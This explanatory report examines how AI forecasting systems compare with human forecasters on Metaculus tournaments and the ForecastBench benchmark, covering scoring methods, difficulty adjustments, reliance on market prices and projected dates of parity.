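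Scaffolding probably accounted for much of the rest. The main finding of Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which covered the fall 2025 tournament, was that scaffolding matters much more once everyone is using the best models. In that tournament, the top five scaffolded bots beat a simple bot with the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. This range is probably too high, because Metaculus chose those five for their high finish. Still, the simple bots kept falling in the rankings. The best standard Metac Bot fell to 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, the first tournament in which no Metac Bot reached the top ten.

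Even here, the effects of models and scaffolding are hard to separate. Metac Bots stay fixed for a whole season, while other bot makers can switch to newer models. Nine of the ten best outside bots in the spring survey used GPT-5.4, which was newer than the model in any of the leading Metac Bots. Of the 33 features Metaculus tested, using GPT-5.4 correlated most strongly with a good score (0.42), but after adjusting for the number of features tested, Metaculus could not rule out chance for any of them. The newest models may also be better at using scaffolding, in which case the two explanations overlap.

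### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, formerly the Quarterly Cup, one of the site's main tournaments for people. Its results have attracted more attention than the Pro comparisons, but they are harder to interpret. In early 2025 the o1 Metac Bot finished 25th of 617, in the top 5%. Wilson and Bash warned that this did not necessarily mean it was better than 95% of participants. The combined human forecast beat the bot team by 4.8 points on the 27 questions that the Cup shared with the bot tournament, but Wilson and Bash considered that sample too small for a significance test.

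Later Cups show why the warning was needed. Many people join a Cup and answer only a few questions, so a bot that answers nearly all of them will outrank most of these people without being especially accurate. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 earlier analyses, reports that a Metac Bot using Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 participants in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 participants who had answered more than 75% of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

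More elaborate bots did better. A bot from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the same Cup. A Cup has few questions (the one in early 2025 had 42), so luck can strongly affect who finishes near the top. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, likened these placings to "exhibition results" rather than stringent head-to-head tests. He had argued a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people, but now thought they were close.

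By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) had cited the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance. The post linked to a September 16 *Economist* article whose title makes the narrower claim that AI beats "some of the best" human forecasters. The narrower claim fits the Pro comparisons better, because by summer 2026 the best bots ranked above six of the ten Pros and below the other four.

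### The June 2027 estimate

In May 2026, before publishing the spring results, Metaculus estimated when a simple bot would catch up with the Pros. It based the estimate on its model leaderboard, for which it runs major models with a fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). The best model was about 16 peer-score points behind the Pros, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. New models had been gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 18 months (16 ÷ 0.9), and Metaculus gave the date as June 2027.

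Eighteen months from May 2026 would be November 2027. June 2027 makes sense if the count starts around December 2025, which is plausible because the leaderboard plots models by release date. If so, the estimate is for when a model that can match the Pros with a simple prompt will be released, and the scores to confirm it would come some months later.

Metaculus judged good scaffolding to be worth about nine months of model progress. That figure is about 8 points, the middle of the range from fall 2025, divided by 0.9 points per month. Subtracting nine months from June 2027 gives September 2026 as a rough date for a well-scaffolded bot to match the Pros.

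In the same synthesis, Metaculus suggested that bots might soon approach the level of an individual Pro, though not that of the Pro team. This was close to what happened for individual bots, the best of which were ranking among the Pros by summer 2026. But bots had already submitted their last spring forecasts when the synthesis appeared, and the combined forecasts of the ten best bots later turned out to be nearly as good as the Pro team's. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported this result on September 2.

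The June 2027 date is still untested because it concerns simple bots, and the best of those ranked only 18th among the bots in spring. Alexander expects general-purpose models to match top humans by the end of 2026, reasoning that they are about six months behind the specialized systems. Metaculus listed several reasons its date could be wrong. Progress may not be linear, and scaffolding may keep adding to the gains from better models. The Pros may also improve, because they can use language models too. In one experiment with 991 participants, those with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo forecast 24–28% more accurately.

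## ForecastBench: current AI against superforecasters' 2024 forecasts

Metaculus pays ten Pros to forecast alongside the bots each time it makes a comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a cheaper method for its benchmark, ForecastBench. It collected superforecasters' forecasts once, in July 2024, and has compared new AI systems with them ever since. This allows a new comparison every two weeks, but the superforecasters and today's systems have never answered the same questions. Much of the disagreement about ForecastBench is over how well statistics can correct for the difference in questions.

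### How the benchmark works

According to *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the institute releases a set of yes-or-no questions every second Sunday, and AI teams have 24 hours to submit probabilities. As in Metaculus's tournaments, nobody knows the answers when the teams submit.

Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates and regularly updated data on subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and sports records. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given month than its recent average. The others are "market questions", such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from the prediction platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. For each dataset question, forecasters predict the outcome at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, so some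 answers won't be known until the mid-2030s. The overall score gives the two types equal weight.

To get human forecasts for comparison, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, and assigned each person 20 questions from a set of 200. The public had an hour to answer, while the superforecasters had nine days and, about halfway through, could see and discuss one another's forecasts. At least three superforecasters answered each question, and on average eight did.

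The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.121 for the public's median and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The superforecasters' lead over both was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The model did better than the public on dataset questions (0.138 versus 0.153) but worse on market questions (0.107 versus 0.089), even though its prompt included the platform's crowd forecast. The best model without the crowd forecast scored 0.136 overall.

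The institute later split the rankings into two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tracks language models on their own, without search tools or market prices. On the tournament leaderboard, teams can use any tools and receive the market price from about ten days before the deadline. The claims about parity come from the tournament leaderboard.

### Comparing forecasts on different questions

Since raw Brier scores depend on the questions, the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score.

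For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market's price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026) reanalyzed ForecastBench's data in a forum post, *The Copier Line*, and found that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003 on the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters' adjusted score was therefore 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173. If a new system scored 0.0600 on questions from 2026 and the market scored 0.0700, the system would have a better raw score than the superforecasters but rank below them, because it beat the market by only 0.0100.

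Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from models that answered more than one set. Suppose the superforecasters score 0.10 on a 2024 set. An older model scores 0.15 on that set and 0.21 on a 2026 set, and a new model scores 0.17 on the 2026 set. The older model did 0.06 worse in 2026, so the institute counts the 2026 questions as 0.06 harder. Subtracting 0.06 from the new model's 0.17 gives 0.11, which puts the new model 0.01 behind the superforecasters instead of 0.07. The actual calculation estimates every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty together.

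This assumes that the older model forecasts as well in 2026 as it did in 2024. If its knowledge has gone out of date, the newer questions will look harder than they are, which overstates the new model's skill. To limit the problem, the institute stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. The comparison then has to go through a series of intermediate models, and each step adds uncertainty.

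Dominus found that harder questions make an entrant look better under the market adjustment, which assumes that a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. When the market's score on a question was worse by 0.10, the average entrant's was worse by only about 0.067. But the effect was much smaller among strong forecasters, and correcting for it moved the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. In the institute's simulations, the market-adjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on unadjusted Brier scores.

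To make the adjusted scores look like ordinary Brier scores, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all the questions. That average changes as new questions resolve, so the superforecasters' published score changes too, though their forecasts are fixed. These changes are easy to misread on the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) introduced in March 2026. The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 only because the average difficulty rose.

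Percentage comparisons are unreliable for the same reason. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converted the market-question results into Brier scores of 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's average difficulty, the AI's error would have been about a third larger for the same gap.

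### From a gap to a statistical tie

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. The median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year, and a linear extrapolation of their scores reached the superforecasters' level in November 2026.

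The institute then opened the tournament to outside teams. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two of these teams had tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One was xAI, which gave its Grok 4.20 model search tools and averaged eight forecasts. The other was the forecasting company Cassi, whose system breaks a question into parts, retrieves news, and combines forecasts from several models.

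| Update | Superforecasters' lead (Brier points) | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.020 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | 0.017 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026, Brier score | 0.017 | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026, Brier Index | 2.7 index points | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

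The last two rows use the same forecasts on different scales. A straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, so changing the scale moved the projected date by two months. Kučinskas and colleagues also warned that the intervals assume progress stays linear, and that they had fitted the lines to a small number of models spanning about two years.

The gap closed sooner than the March projections implied. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and Cassi's newest system passed them on market questions at the end of June. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These are one-sided tests, so values below 0.5 imply that each system was still slightly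 behind, though Cassi's result was close to a tie.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is also an easier standard to meet than the one in the projections, which gave the date when the trend line would reach the superforecasters' score.

The institute said that the results were more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than beating them, that they could change as more questions resolved, and that the comparison with 2024 was becoming less reliable. It planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in fall 2026, but does not appear to have published any results by early December. Alexander's November post still relied on the July announcement.

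### Is the human baseline fair?

The most persistent critic, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a financial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast*, a response to the July announcement, objected that the institute was comparing constantly improving AI with a "frozen" human baseline.

The age of the superforecasters' forecasts matters because the statistical comparison with current AI spans a growing gap in time, and because superforecasters may have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves. A new round of superforecaster predictions would fix both problems for a while. The age of the forecasts is not unfair in itself, because the superforecasters answered 2024 questions with 2024 information.

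Good Judgment expects a new round to repeat the other flaws it sees, starting with how the superforecasters worked. It says that at least 16 superforecasters typically work on each client question, in teams, and update their forecasts as news comes in. In April it said that the study's participants "did not work in teams", which overlooks the group stage. Its July wording, "largely alone, with minimal updating", is more accurate. The 2024 forecasts therefore probably understate what superforecasters can do at their best, though nobody has measured by how much.

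Good Judgment also argues that the questions favor machines. Dataset questions reward looking up a series and calculating how often something has happened, and AI developers now know the templates. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The questions resolved so far also tend to be short-range.

The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, and considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways. But half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, according to Dominus, so their outcomes already seem nearly certain.

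ForecastBench may also miss skills that matter to people who use forecasts. In the original study, language models did especially badly at forecasting combinations of two events. Institute staff told Alexander that in a test about a year earlier, AI had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions but expected it to improve gradually.

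A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that one model was compared with a whole crowd. That was reasonable for GPT-4.5, but it applies less to the systems that reached parity in 2026, at least those from xAI and Cassi, because they also average or combine several forecasts. Those systems may have matched a panel of about eight superforecasters, not just one.

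### Do the systems beat the market?

On market questions, every tournament entrant can start from the market price. In the October 2025 results, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that this copying worked but that it revealed little about the model's abilities. The superforecasters had the prices too, and some cited them in their reasoning.

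Dominus tested whether entrants had beaten the market. Anyone who submitted the market price from the due date would get an adjusted score of zero. Of 527 entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly below zero, and none scored significantly above it after a correction for running so many tests.

The prompts gave entrants a price ten days older than the one in the scoring formula, and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 against 0.0767. The post's description of this test as a comparison with the price entrants "were shown" is therefore not quite accurate, since an entrant could beat that price and still fail. In a simpler count that ignores sampling error, 69 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored above the level they would have reached by copying the older price.

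Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to passing, beating the due-date price by 0.0220 and 0.0173 respectively. Taken individually, both leads are statistically significant (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus argues that testing these two without the correction is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human standard. But the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it ranked so high on market questions, so its lead may be partly luck.

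The two differ by only 0.0047. Their confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference, so Cassi's higher rank on market questions could easily be due to chance.

Good Judgment complained that nobody had explored whether the top systems were forecasting independently or repackaging market prices. Cassi had partly answered this in January. Its system made its own forecast, compared it with the market price, and had a language model reconsider if they were far apart. This step improved its score by nearly 0.01. If that figure is for the overall score, the improvement on market questions alone was nearly 0.02, about as large as the later version's lead over the market.

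The price makes an even bigger difference to simple models. The same models had a median Brier Index of 68.1 on market questions when the institute gave them the price and 51.5 when it didn't. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* backtest on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market-based trackers and did about as well as the market. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but this is its own account of its record on one narrow subject.

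A system that slightly improves on a market price is still useful, but the result is weak evidence of how well it would forecast an event that has no market.

### What superforecasters expected

In February 2026 the institute published a survey on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

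Good Judgment considers that misleading, because many who gave early dates also said that the milestone wouldn't mean much. They pointed to the frozen baseline and the data-heavy questions. One noted that with enough systems entering every two weeks, a system would eventually beat the score by chance. Another expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI. The statistical tie came five months after the survey. Although it wasn't a win, it suggests that all three medians were too late.

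### Why Metaculus gave a later date

In May 2026, Metaculus compared its own estimate, June 2027, with the institute's estimate from October, which was November 2026, and attributed the difference partly to their methods. By the time of this comparison, the institute had already moved its projection to May 2027, only a month before Metaculus's. Even a seven-month difference would have needed little explanation, because the intervals were about two years wide.

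The methods differ, but only some of the differences would make Metaculus's date later. Metaculus includes numeric and multiple-choice questions, which bots handled badly in 2025. Its estimate was also for simple bots, whereas the institute's trend has included elaborate systems such as Cassi's since January. Metaculus's human standard is tougher too, because the Pros answer current questions, discuss each one and can use current AI tools. But Metaculus's simple bots read the news and combine five forecasts, while the institute's own models do neither, which should have made Metaculus's date earlier. Market prices may partly make up for the missing news, since traders have already read it.

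By summer 2026, neither the institute nor Wilson could distinguish the best AI's performance from that of their human experts. That summer, FutureSearch (2026) reported that its agent ranked first of 163 bots in the Metaculus tournament and ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench.

The agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, because the two comparisons have different weaknesses. Metaculus has few shared questions, but bots and Pros answer them at the same time, so it needs no adjustment for difficulty. ForecastBench has far more AI forecasts, but its human forecasts cover only one set of questions from 2024.
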